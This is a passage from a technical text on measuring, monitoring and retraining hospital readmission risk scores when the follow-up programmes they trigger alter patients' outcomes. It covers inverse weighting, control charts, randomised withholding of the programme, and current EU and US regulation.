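Inverse weighting, which can help to build a score, can also help to check one. Let *w* be 1 divided by a patient's chance of going untreated if the patient was untreated, and 0 if the patient was treated. *F* is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for the rest, *Y* is 1 for patients who return, and *s* is the score. The positive predictive value for untreated risk is

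$$\text{PPV}_0=\frac{\sum_i F_i\,w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i F_i\,w_i}$$

In the example, a fifth of the flagged patients who live alone went untreated, so each of those untreated patients has a weight of 5. Each untreated patient who lives with others has a weight of 1.67. The 90 returns in the first group count as 450 and the 90 in the second as 150, for a total of 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. With only 800 untreated patients, the 95% interval is about 26% to 34%.

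For the AUROC, the analyst compares every untreated patient *i* who returned with every untreated patient *j* who did not, and multiplies their weights:

$$\text{AUROC}_0=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}w_i w_j\,Y_i(1-Y_j)\,\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}w_i w_j\,Y_i(1-Y_j)}$$

The top line counts the pairs the score ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the unflagged patients all went untreated, so each has a weight of 1, and the estimate is 0.63, which is correct. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, prove that this estimate is valid even if the score is a poor model of untreated risk, which matters because an auditor can't assume the score is a good one.

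The weights come from a model of who gets treated, and that model may be wrong. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, add a second model, which predicts each patient's untreated risk *m*. They then replace every outcome with

$$\tilde Y_i=m_i+w_i\,(Y_i-m_i)$$

The method assigns each treated patient their predicted risk of readmission without treatment, and uses the outcomes of untreated patients to correct errors in the predictions. The average of these values among flagged patients is the estimated positive predictive value. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model of readmission risk or the model of who gets treated is correct.

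Coston and colleagues tried the doubly robust check on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers compared two models that predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. One model was trained on all past calls, the other only on calls that nobody investigated. The first looked better on all calls, and the two looked equally good on the calls without an investigation. The second did better on the doubly robust check. Nobody knows these families' true risk without an investigation, but a separate test gave that result some support. When the researchers used the two models to predict which children would later go into care, the first had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second 0.62.

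When patients start a programme on different days, measuring accuracy takes one more step. If a patient's first call comes on day six, the first five days still show what happens without help. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, count such a patient as untreated until treatment starts, then drop the patient and give more weight to similar people who are still untreated. This also avoids assuming that a patient who returned early was never going to get the programme. They cite a review of 13 studies that had predicted risk under a chosen treatment, none of which had checked the accuracy of its predictions.

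### When the weights fail

Weighting can't correct for a factor that nobody recorded, so without data on living arrangements the predictive value would be 22.5% again. Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated a hidden factor that affected both treatment and outcome. The weighted observed-to-expected ratio was 0.67 when the factor's effect was moderate and 0.38 when it was strong. The correct ratio was 1 in both cases, and ignoring treatment gave about 0.75, so weighting made the error worse. Readmission programmes can have the same problem, as with Kaiser's hand-picked referrals.

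Weighting fails for a different reason when treatment follows a strict threshold, because almost no patients above it are left untreated. In another simulation, 95% of patients with a risk above 18% got treatment. The true AUROC was 0.67, but the weighted estimate averaged 0.57, worse than either of the simple methods. It also varied more from one simulated group to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.02 for the correct analysis. Capping the largest weights raised the average only to 0.60.

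### Finding untreated patients above a strict threshold

If every flagged patient normally gets the programme, the hospital needs a way to observe some flagged patients without it. It can pause the programme, withhold it from some flagged patients at random, or use the control arm of a trial.

A two-month pause in the worked example would give the auditor about 333 untreated flagged patients, enough to estimate a 30% return rate to within about five percentage points. The pause would cause about 33 extra readmissions if the programme prevents a third of them, or about 10 if it prevents a tenth. Chen and colleagues, who reported the trial of phone calls at Michigan, point out that the hospital may also have to furlough the programme's staff or find them other work. The ethical objection is that all patients who leave in those two months lose the help, including those who need it most. The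 two months may also be unrepresentative of the rest of the year, particularly if they fall in winter.

Leaving out one flagged patient in six at random for a year gives the same 333 patients and the same number of extra readmissions, but it covers every season and the staff keep working. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested this design in a simulation with real laboratory records from Stanford. The models alerted doctors when a blood test's result was predictable enough to skip the test, and a skipped test leaves no result to check the model against. The AUROC on the remaining tests was as much as 20% too low. When the system randomly withheld some alerts and the analysts weighted those cases by 1 divided by the chance of withholding, the estimated AUROC matched the true value on average, though it became less precise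 as the system withheld fewer alerts. The study did not cover readmission, but the weights work in the same way there, and the hospital knows them exactly because it sets the chance of leaving a patient out.

The objection to a lottery is that the hospital knowingly denies help to patients it has scored as high-risk. This objection is weaker if staff can't reach everyone anyway. A hospital with time for only 1,700 of its 2,000 flagged patients can choose the 300 who miss out at random without reducing the total amount of help, although a nurse might have chosen better.

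An auditor can use the control arm of a finished trial without extra expense or harm to more patients, but the trial itself cost money and its control patients went without help. At Michigan, the calls were already an established service, and patients in the control arm lost them without being asked because the university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent. A control arm also covers only eligible patients. If the trial took only high-scoring patients, an auditor can use it to estimate the score's positive predictive value but not its AUROC for the whole hospital.

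### Using both arms of a trial

Control arms are often too small to show whether one score is more accurate than another. Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use the treated patients as well. The naive method calculates the AUROC separately in each arm and averages the two:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{naive}}=(1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{control}}+\pi\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{programme}}$$

The programme arm's figure is wrong for untreated risk, because the programme has changed who returns. Chen and colleagues worked out the size of the error, defined as the true AUROC minus the estimate:

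$$\text{bias}=\alpha\delta-\beta\sigma,\qquad \beta=\frac{\pi}{\mu_1(1-\mu_1)},\qquad \alpha=\beta\,\tau\,(1-\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

The values in the table are for a hypothetical trial that assigns half of the 10,000 patients to the programme. The programme cuts flagged patients' risk by a third and has no effect on unflagged patients.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *π* | Chance of being assigned to the programme | 0.5 |
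| *μ*₀ | Readmission rate in the control arm | 0.14 |
| *μ*₁ | Readmission rate in the programme arm | 0.12 |
| *τ* | Average effect, *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, which is negative if the programme helps | −0.02 |
| *δ* | The score's true AUROC minus 0.5 | 0.133 |
| *σ* | Covariance between patients' rank on the score, from 0 to 1, and the programme's effect on their risk | −0.008 |
| *α* | From the formula | −0.070 |
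| *β* | From the formula | 4.73 |

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here *σ* is negative because risk falls more for patients with higher scores. The bias is 0.029, so the naive average is 0.604 when the true AUROC is 0.633. With a weaker programme, the error can be tiny. If Michigan's calls prevented a tenth of readmissions at every level of risk, the measured AUROC for a score with a true AUROC of 0.70 would be only about 0.003 too low.

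A small error can still matter when a hospital has to choose between two scores. Write *θ* for a score's true AUROC and *θ̂* for its expected naive average. Since *θ̂* is *θ* minus the bias,

$$\hat\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta+\frac{\alpha}{2}+\beta\sigma$$

and therefore, for scores 1 and 2,

$$\theta_1-\theta_2=\frac{(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2)-\beta(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)}{1-\alpha}$$

The denominator is always positive, because *α* equals *π* times 1 − *μ*₀(1 − *μ*₀)/[*μ*₁(1 − *μ*₁)], which is less than 1. If score 1 has the higher naive average, it is actually the worse score exactly when

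$$\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2<\beta(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)$$

The paper's theorem has the inequality reversed and *δ* in place of *σ*, but its proof leads to the version here.

The naive average favours scores that rank patients highly even though the programme can't help them. Suppose 1,000 patients with advanced heart failure have a 30% risk of readmission with or without the programme. Another 1,000, whose medicines have just changed, have a 32% risk that the programme lowers to 12%. The other 8,000 have a 10% risk with or without it. Score A flags the heart failure patients, and score B flags those with new medicines. B predicts untreated risk slightly more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.573 compared with 0.565 for A. But in a trial with equal arms, the naive average is 0.574 for A and 0.536 for B, so a hospital that relied on it would choose A and give the programme to patients who don't benefit.

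Chen and colleagues correct the programme arm in two ways. In the first, they use the control arm to model untreated risk and ignore the treated patients' actual outcomes. A treated patient with an estimated untreated risk of 30% instead counts as 0.3 of a patient who returned and 0.7 of one who did not.

The second keeps the treated patients' outcomes and adjusts them by the programme's estimated effect. If the programme lowers a patient's risk by ten percentage points, a patient who did not return counts as 0.1 of a return and 0.9 of a non-return. A patient who returned counts as 1.1 returns and −0.1 of a non-return. In the hypothetical trial, 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients in the programme arm return. The adjusted total is 200 × 1.1 + 800 × 0.1, or 300, the number who would have returned without the programme. The final estimate averages the two corrected AUROCs and combines that average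 with the control arm's AUROC, using *π* as before.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets, only one of which concerned readmission. On artificial data with samples of 200, its estimates had smaller errors than those from the control arm alone for most models, even when the estimates of risk and effect were poor. The second dataset covered 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested each patient's bacteria against two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both outcomes for every patient. With samples of up to 1,000, the new method ranked 31 models more accurately than the control arm alone did, while the naive average ranked them less accurately.

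The third dataset was the Michigan trial. The researchers measured how many patients each method needed for an 80% chance of finding that Epic's model predicts readmission better than LACE. The control-only method needed more than 1,000 patients in the trial as a whole, the naive average nearly 500, and the new method 200.

That fivefold reduction in the number of patients needed is less convincing than the other two results. Nobody knows the true AUROC of either score at Michigan, so a method that wrongly favoured Epic's model would also seem to need fewer patients. A sample of 200 includes only about 85 control patients, of whom about 16 returned, which is very little data for a model of untreated risk. Replacing real outcomes with that model's predictions makes the estimate less variable whether or not the predictions are right. An auditor could reasonably report the new estimate alongside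 the control-only one, but shouldn't rely on the new one if the two disagree.

### Accuracy and the number of readmissions prevented

A hospital can't tell from a score's accuracy alone how many readmissions it will prevent, even if that accuracy is measured correctly. Schuler and colleagues showed in 2020 that the true positives in untreated records, meaning the flagged patients who returned, set only an upper limit. If the programme prevents half of these readmissions regardless of the patient, using a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 and using one with 80 prevents 40, so the more sensitive model is better.

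That stops being true when treatment helps some patients more than others. In their example, two models each find 100 of the 200 patients who will have a bad outcome. One finds patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, and the other finds patients who will respond. Both models have a sensitivity of 50%, but only the second does much good.

They also ran a simulation in which the "patients" were objects drifting along a line, and the bad outcome was drifting too far to the right. An alert triggered a push to the left, which could come too late. On old data, a threshold of 0.2 gave 908 alerts (77% correct), and a threshold of 0.4 gave 435 (80% correct). In the simulated trial, the lower threshold prevented 606 bad outcomes and the higher one 74. The higher threshold had a slightly better positive predictive value, but most of the objects were already moving too fast to stop when its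 alerts went off. A readmission score that becomes accurate only on the last day of the stay could have the same weakness.

If a score updates during the stay, the analyst also has to decide what counts as one prediction. Schuler and colleagues applied three common counting methods to Kaiser's alerts for hospital patients whose condition is getting worse. At one threshold, the methods gave 28,879, 8,351 and 904 true positives from the same data. The researchers recommend the method that gave 8,351, which counts only each patient's first alert. For a readmission score, the auditor should use one score per stay, preferably the one staff saw when they decided whom to enrol.

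Decision curve analysis, a popular attempt to measure a score's usefulness directly, weighs true positives against false alarms. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) warns that this method too can mislead when the value of treatment differs between groups of patients.

### A procedure for an audit

The auditor should first request the log of scores, thresholds and care for a period in which the hospital used one version of the model, along with records of deaths and readmissions to other hospitals. Published studies are a poor guide to how much detail to request. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that researchers often described treatment too briefly for readers to judge its effect on accuracy. The auditor should also ask for any trial data, records from before the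 programme, and the dates of every change to the threshold or the model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* explains that updating a model, like moving a threshold, can mean that similar patients get treatment at one time but not at another.

The calculations then go in this order:

1. Calculate the usual accuracy figures on everyone, and label them as accuracy under current care.
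2. Divide patients into bands by score and count how many in each band went untreated. If the share is around 5% or less, as in the simulation with the 18% threshold, report no weighted figure for that band.
3. If chance decided who went untreated, use those patients, weighted by the known odds. Otherwise, estimate the odds from everything recorded about who got the programme.
4. Calculate the weighted positive predictive value, AUROC and observed-to-expected ratio, each with a 95% interval.
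5. Unless chance decided who went untreated, work out how large an unrecorded difference would change the verdict. In the example without data on living arrangements, the score seems to overstate risk by a third. It would be exactly right if the treated patients' untreated risk was 35% instead of 22.5%, and in that example it was.

Even a careful auditor can't tell from the raw figures whether the score has got worse or whether the programme is useless. If every flagged patient got the programme, the auditor also can't estimate the flagged group's untreated risk from that year's records. Good weighted figures show that the score finds patients who would be readmitted without the programme, but not whether the programme prevents any of those readmissions.

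## Watching the score over time

An audit evaluates a period that has already ended. A hospital that keeps using its score also has to decide, as each new outcome arrives, whether there is enough evidence of a change to raise an alarm. Repeating the audit every month is a poor way to do this. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

### Control charts

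In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting when a production line starts turning out too many faulty items, and medicine later borrowed such methods. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a related test that statisticians applied after the fact to deaths at Bristol's children's heart unit and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor and serial murderer.

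A control chart plots two lines over time. One is a statistic that grows as evidence of a change builds up, and the other is a limit. When the statistic crosses the limit, the chart raises an alarm. Page's statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To check a positive predictive value of *c* among flagged patients, it is

$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+c-Y_t\right)$$

where *t* counts flagged patients and *Y* is 1 for a patient who returns and 0 for one who doesn't. In the example with 10,000 patients, *c* is 0.30. Each flagged patient who stays at home adds 0.3 to the total, and each one who returns subtracts 0.7. If 30% return, the steps cancel out on average and the total wanders near zero. If only 20% return, it climbs by about 10 for every 100 patients. The total never falls below zero, so a good spell in spring can't hide a bad one that starts in autumn.

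The limit depends on how many false alarms the hospital will accept. With 2,000 flagged patients a year, a limit of about 40 gives a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. If the return rate drops to 20%, the total takes about ten weeks to reach 40. Cutting the chance of a false alarm to 1% raises the limit to about 58 and the delay to nearly 15 weeks. The hospital must also wait 30 days for each outcome, which delays every alarm by about another month.

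In the example, the programme lowers the return rate to 20%, and this chart would raise an alarm about ten weeks after the launch. The alarm would result from the programme's success, since the score is as accurate as before. A programme that prevents only a tenth of readmissions, about the share at Kaiser, would trigger an alarm after about seven months on average. Common advice makes hospitals likely to mistake this success for a loss of accuracy. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends monitoring sensitivity and positive predictive value, and both fall when a programme works.

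Its advice to begin with a silent trial is more helpful. The hospital calculates scores for a while without showing them to anyone, so it can set the chart's starting values using outcomes the scores haven't affected.

### How follow-up distorts the two predictive values

A chart that leaves out treated patients is also misleading, because staff respond to differences in risk within both the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose half of the 2,000 flagged patients have an untreated risk of 40% and half have a risk of 20%. Among the 8,000 unflagged patients, 2,000 have a risk of 16% and 6,000 have a risk of 8%. Staff can see the scores and arrange more follow-up for patients with higher scores.

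| Group | Patients | Followed up | Not followed up | Return rate without follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 40% risk | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40% |
| Flagged, 20% risk | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Unflagged, 16% risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Unflagged, 8% risk | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 8% |

Among flagged patients without follow-up, 240 of 1,000 return, so the positive predictive value seems to be 24% instead of 30%. Among unflagged patients without follow-up, 640 of 7,000 return, so the negative predictive value seems to be 90.9% instead of 90%. Both errors arise because patients without follow-up have lower risks than the rest of their group.

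The low positive predictive value causes false alarms, while the inflated negative predictive value can hide a real decline in the score's performance. Ansari and colleagues' proof that the negative predictive value stays the same doesn't apply here, because staff also respond to scores below the threshold.

### Three things a chart can check

In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2024), Jean Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use readmission as their test case for monitoring under these conditions. They imagine a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. A clinician sees both predictions and decides whether to schedule the appointment. The paper compares three criteria for raising an alarm.

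| Criterion | When it is broken | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The positive or negative predictive value falls below a set level | A decline in one group can disappear in the average |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Either value falls below its level in any group chosen in advance | The hospital needs more data at the start and has to choose the right groups |
| Overconfidence | Predictions are more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient | The result is harder to interpret, and a model that was never well calibrated will set it off |

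In symbols, the overconfidence criterion requires that

$$s\,\big(f(x,a)-P(Y(a)=1\mid X=x)\big)\le\delta$$

for every kind of patient *x* and both care options *a*. Here *f* is the predicted risk, and *s* is 1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below. The tolerance *δ* was two percentage points in the study. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% and a true risk of 70% breaks the rule, as does one with a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 20%.

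A hospital would have to change the 50% dividing line, because most readmission risks are well below it. A score that gives 30% to patients whose true risk is 20% would pass, since 30% is closer to 50%. Using the programme's threshold as the dividing line would catch this error.

### Ordinary care or randomised care

The data for each chart can come from ordinary care, where clinicians choose who gets follow-up, or from randomised care, where patients are assigned to follow-up by lottery. In the study's version of randomised care, each patient is more likely to get the option the model recommends but has some chance of getting the other.

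To check average or subgroup accuracy, the chart needs the same inverse weights as an audit. For the positive predictive value without follow-up, the statistic is

$$C(t)=\max_{\tau\le t}\;\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}F_i\,(c-w_iY_i)$$

where *F* marks the flagged patients, *w* is the inverse weight, and *τ* is the patient at whom the change might have begun. The chart tries every possible starting point and keeps the largest total.

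The hospital knows the weights if it uses a lottery, but in ordinary care it has to estimate them. To do so, it must use the model for some time before monitoring starts and learn how clinicians respond to it. It must also assume positivity and no unmeasured confounding. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then follow it more closely.

The overconfidence chart compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the care that the patient actually received, so it doesn't require weights, positivity or a preliminary period. In ordinary care, it still requires that there be no unmeasured confounding. It also requires a model that predicts risk both with and without follow-up, whereas LACE and Epic's model each give a single number.

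### How the six combinations compared

Feng and colleagues tested each of the three criteria with each source of data in a simulation. They trained a model on 5,000 artificial patients, left it unchanged, and monitored it over 4,000 more. Each chart had a 10% chance of a false alarm over that period. After patient 500, the true risks moved 10 or 20 percentage points towards 50%, so the predictions became too extreme. The change affected everyone, a known subgroup of 40% of patients, or a subgroup of 35% that was defined incorrectly in the charts. It applied either to risk with follow-up or to risk without it, which made 12 scenarios.

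| Criterion | Ordinary care | Randomised care |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Slower than overconfidence; better than subgroups in some scenarios and worse in others | Faster than ordinary care if risk with follow-up changed, slower if risk without it changed |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Slower than overconfidence; best compared with the average when the decline was in a known group | The same pattern |
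| Overconfidence | Most likely to detect the change, especially a small or rare one | About the same as in ordinary care |

The paper plots the share of simulations in which each chart had raised an alarm by each point in time, but doesn't give average detection times. Randomisation slowed detection in some scenarios because it left fewer patients without follow-up, and those were the patients whose risk had changed.

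The researchers also tried a seventh chart that ignored the effect of treatment decisions. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but only because it was close to an alarm before anything went wrong. The measured positive predictive value had dropped as soon as clinicians began using the model. In other scenarios, the chart was among the slowest.

Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in ordinary care is a reasonable choice for a readmission model, perhaps after recalibrating it. A hospital would then not need to run a lottery. But their simulation had no unmeasured confounding, and Kaiser's hand-picked referrals show how badly that assumption can fail. The simulated patients also had only two characteristics, and about half of them would have returned without follow-up, far more than in any ordinary hospital.

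### Comparing patients with the same score

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method from the same group that suits a score predicting only untreated risk. The method monitors only the patients who got no extra treatment, but compares them with others who had the same predicted risk. In the example above, the flagged patients without follow-up returned at a rate of 24% because most of them were from the 20% group. The rates within the two groups were still 40% and 20%. If staff come to trust the score more and treat more of the 40% group, the overall rate will fall again, but the rate within each group won't.

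This works if staff choose among patients with the same score more or less at random. It can also work if their choices are biased, provided the size of the bias stays constant. Suppose nurses always leave the healthier patients untreated, so that untreated patients with a score of 30% return at a rate of 24%. If that rate later drops to 14%, the true risk has also dropped by ten percentage points, although neither rate is the true risk. The hospital can detect the change without knowing the size of the bias.

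The statistic is another cumulative sum. In one version it is

$$C(t)=\max_{\tau\le t}\left\|\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}(Y_i-p_i)\,Z_i\right\|$$

where the sum covers untreated patients only, *p* is the risk expected from earlier patients with similar scores, and *Z* is a short list of numbers such as 1 and the patient's score. The bars mean adding up the sizes of the totals, ignoring their signs. Including the score in *Z* matters when high-risk patients start to return less often and low-risk patients more often. Those errors could cancel out in a simple count, but not in a total that gives more weight to high scores.

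Because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing, the limit must change too. The computer uses the actual sequence of scores to simulate many sets of outcomes in which nothing has gone wrong, then sets the limit so that only the permitted share of these simulations has crossed it by each date. In tests with a target of 10%, the false alarm rate was above the target when the chart started with few patients and matched it when the chart started with enough.

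When clinicians rely heavily on the score, the chart can still have too little data to detect a change promptly. The researchers simulated clinicians who ignored the model, clinicians who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Trust in the model made little difference to how soon the chart raised an alarm when risks changed equally at both ends of the range. But when the change was largest among high-risk patients, strong trust delayed the alarm substantially, because few of those patients went untreated. A hospital that enrols every flagged patient has the same problem and needs a lottery or outside data.

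Retraining can also delay or prevent the chart's alarms. When the researchers introduced a large change, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. When the change was small, retraining often corrected the model before the chart signaled a problem, and fewer than half the simulations ended in an alarm. The hospital has to use different patients for retraining and monitoring, or the chart's assumptions no longer hold.

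The method has been tried once on real records, which came from surgery rather than discharge. The team trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic, using records from San Francisco up to May 2019, then replayed later records as if the model had been in use. Patients who had at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. With the chance of a false alarm set at 20%, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020, roughly half a year after its statistic started to climb in May. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart couldn't show which of these was responsible.

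Ansari and colleagues object that the 2022 method loses power as clinicians trust a model more, which is also when treatment distorts the figures most. They add that the 2024 charts for predictive values assume nobody used the treatment before the model was introduced. Many hospitals, however, were already phoning some patients when they adopted a score. Neither method estimates how much accuracy has changed, so a hospital would need a separate audit after an alarm.

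Their own method does give an amount. It divides the model's effect on the overall readmission rate by the share of patients flagged, then subtracts the result from the observed positive predictive value. In the worked example, the overall rate fell from 14% to 12% and the hospital flagged 20% of patients. The corrected value is 20% − (−2%/0.20), or 30%, which is right. But the hospital must already know the programme's effect, which the trials described earlier leave very uncertain for most programmes.

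### Telling success from failure

After an alarm, the most useful comparison is among flagged patients whom a lottery left out of the programme. The table uses the worked example, where the score predicts a 30% readmission risk for flagged patients and 10% for the rest. In the table, a "working" programme prevents a third of readmissions.

| What has happened | Flagged patients in general | Unflagged patients | Flagged patients left out at random | Inputs to the score |
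|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme works and the score is accurate | 20% | 10% | 30% | Steady |
| The programme does nothing, and a new drug has cut flagged patients' risk by a third | 20% | 10% | 20% | Steady, unless the score counts medicines |
| The programme does nothing, and everyone's risk has fallen by a third | 20% | 6.7% | 20% | Steady, or fewer recent admissions |
| The programme works, but flagged patients have become sicker | 30% | 10% | 45% | May show more illness |
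| Staff have stopped delivering the programme | 30% | 10% | 30% | Steady |
| The programme works, but staff neglect everyone else | 20% | 11% | 30% | Steady |
| A data fault has made the flag meaningless, though the programme works | 9% | 14% | 14% | Sudden jump or missing values |

A hospital can tell the top two rows apart only by looking at the patients left out of the programme at random. If 30% of its flagged patients return, the patients left out also show whether the programme has stopped or is helping a sicker group.

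Measuring untreated patients' risk takes time. If the hospital leaves one flagged patient in six out of the programme, it has about 333 untreated patients a year. A chart of these patients alone, with the same 10% chance of a false alarm, would take about 24 weeks to show that their risk had fallen from 30% to 20%, compared with ten weeks for the misleading chart of all flagged patients. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 27%, would take about 1,800 untreated patients, or more than five years of the lottery. A hospital with a typical programme may therefore never be sure which row of the table describes it.

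Hospitals can check the score's inputs without waiting 30 days for readmission outcomes. If a laboratory starts reporting sodium in a new format and the HOSPITAL score stops reading it, a count of missing values will reveal the fault the same day. But the score can become inaccurate even when its inputs are steady, because a new drug can lower patients' risk without changing their blood results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance.

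The hospital should investigate an alarm before anyone retrains the score or switches it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if accuracy fell because the model was helping patients, removing it would harm them. The hospital should check the inputs first, then the log of who received the programme, and then the patients left out at random. Before withdrawing the score, it needs another way to choose patients, or the programme may stop too.

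### What the rules require

Regulators encourage monitoring, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify a method for detecting a decline in performance. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after launch.

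The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to remain suitably accurate throughout their use. If a system continues to learn after launch, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

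A readmission score would probably count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval before sale, but the passage on feedback loops may not cover it. Most readmission scores stay fixed until somebody retrains them. It is unclear whether a model that a hospital retrains once a year "continues to learn", even though its retraining data have the same problem.

The US FDA regulates decision-support software only if it counts as a medical device. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease or condition did not qualify for the main exemption. The 2026 version drops that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The new guidance also lists a risk score among the products the agency doesn't intend to regulate, though McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that the inputs must have established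 relevance to the recommendation.

It is unclear whether this exemption covers readmission scores. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes an FDA example in which software that predicts future cardiovascular risk can be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts imminent events can't. The thirty-day window of a readmission score falls somewhere between the two, and a readmission is not a disease. The exemption also requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which is difficult when the model's weights are a trade secret, as Epic's are.

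If a score counts as a device, the FDA's guidance on planned changes is relevant. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) cites the December 2024 version. Under the guidance, a manufacturer can describe future updates, and how it will test them, when it first applies for approval, so it doesn't need a new application for each one. The guidance places no duty on a hospital whose score is not a device.

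The American rules that most clearly covered readmission scores are about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including how the developer will monitor and maintain it. The developer has also had to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) names readmission scores as an example of such a tool. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes these "model card" requirements (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

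Most of the rule in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, a hospital that buys a readmission score will have to negotiate for this information in its contract. The hospital should ask whether the vendor's accuracy figures include patients who received extra help, and whether the vendor will give notice before changing the model.

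## Updating a score whose use has altered its data

Patients and treatments change, so a hospital that uses a readmission score for years will eventually want to update it, perhaps after a monitoring chart has raised an alarm. Hospitals usually do this by retraining the model on the latest records. Naive updating means retraining without correcting for the care that the old score prompted.

### A programme that switches on and off

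In the example with 10,000 patients, 2,000 have an untreated risk of 30% and the other 8,000 have a risk of 10%. Suppose the hospital offers the programme to everyone with a score above 25% and retrains the model each year using only that year's records.

In the first year the programme cuts the flagged patients' readmission risk from 30% to 20%, so the retrained model scores them at 20%. That is below the threshold, so nobody offers them the programme in the second year. Their risk goes back to 30%, and the next update flags them again.

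| Year | Score of the 2,000 patients | Offered the programme | Share who return | Readmissions in the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 20% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 30% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 20% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 30% | 1,400 |

The hospital prevents an average of 100 readmissions a year instead of 200. The analyst would not detect this shortfall with the usual tests. If she checks the new model on records set aside from each year, it will look perfectly calibrated, because those records come from the same year as the training data.

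Training on all the accumulated records doesn't help. After the first year, the average readmission rate is 25% (30% before the programme and 20% with it), which is not above the threshold, so the patients still lose the programme. A year without it raises the average to 26.7%, and they get it back. Another year with it lowers the average to 25% again.

How many patients this affects depends on how well the programme works. With a threshold *T* and a programme that prevents a share *e* of readmissions, a naive update drops patients whose untreated risk *p* satisfies

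$$T<p\le\frac{T}{1-e}$$

Naive updating does the most damage when an effective programme uses a fixed threshold. If the programme prevents a third of readmissions, everyone whose risk without it is between 25% and 37.5% loses their place. If it prevents a tenth, as Kaiser's may, only those between 25% and 27.8% do, and the 2,000 patients in the example would keep their places. Those patients would also keep their places if the hospital enrolled the fifth of patients with the highest scores instead of using a threshold.

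### When repeated updates settle down

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when naive updates continue indefinitely. For one kind of patient, let *z* be the score and *h*(*z*) the risk that remains after staff have responded to it. The next model learns that remaining risk, so

$$z_{\text{next}}=h(z)$$

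A higher score brings more help, and more help lowers the risk, so *h* slopes downwards. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, a score *z*\* for which *h*(*z*\*) = *z*\*. If staff respond to that score, the patient's resulting risk equals it, so retraining leaves the score unchanged.

Whether the updates reach this point depends on the slope of *h* there. Near *z*\*, each update multiplies the difference between the score and *z*\* by roughly that slope, which is negative, so the scores land alternately above and below *z*\*. If the slope is between 0 and −1, the difference shrinks and the scores settle. If it is steeper, then by the theorem the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at *z*\*.

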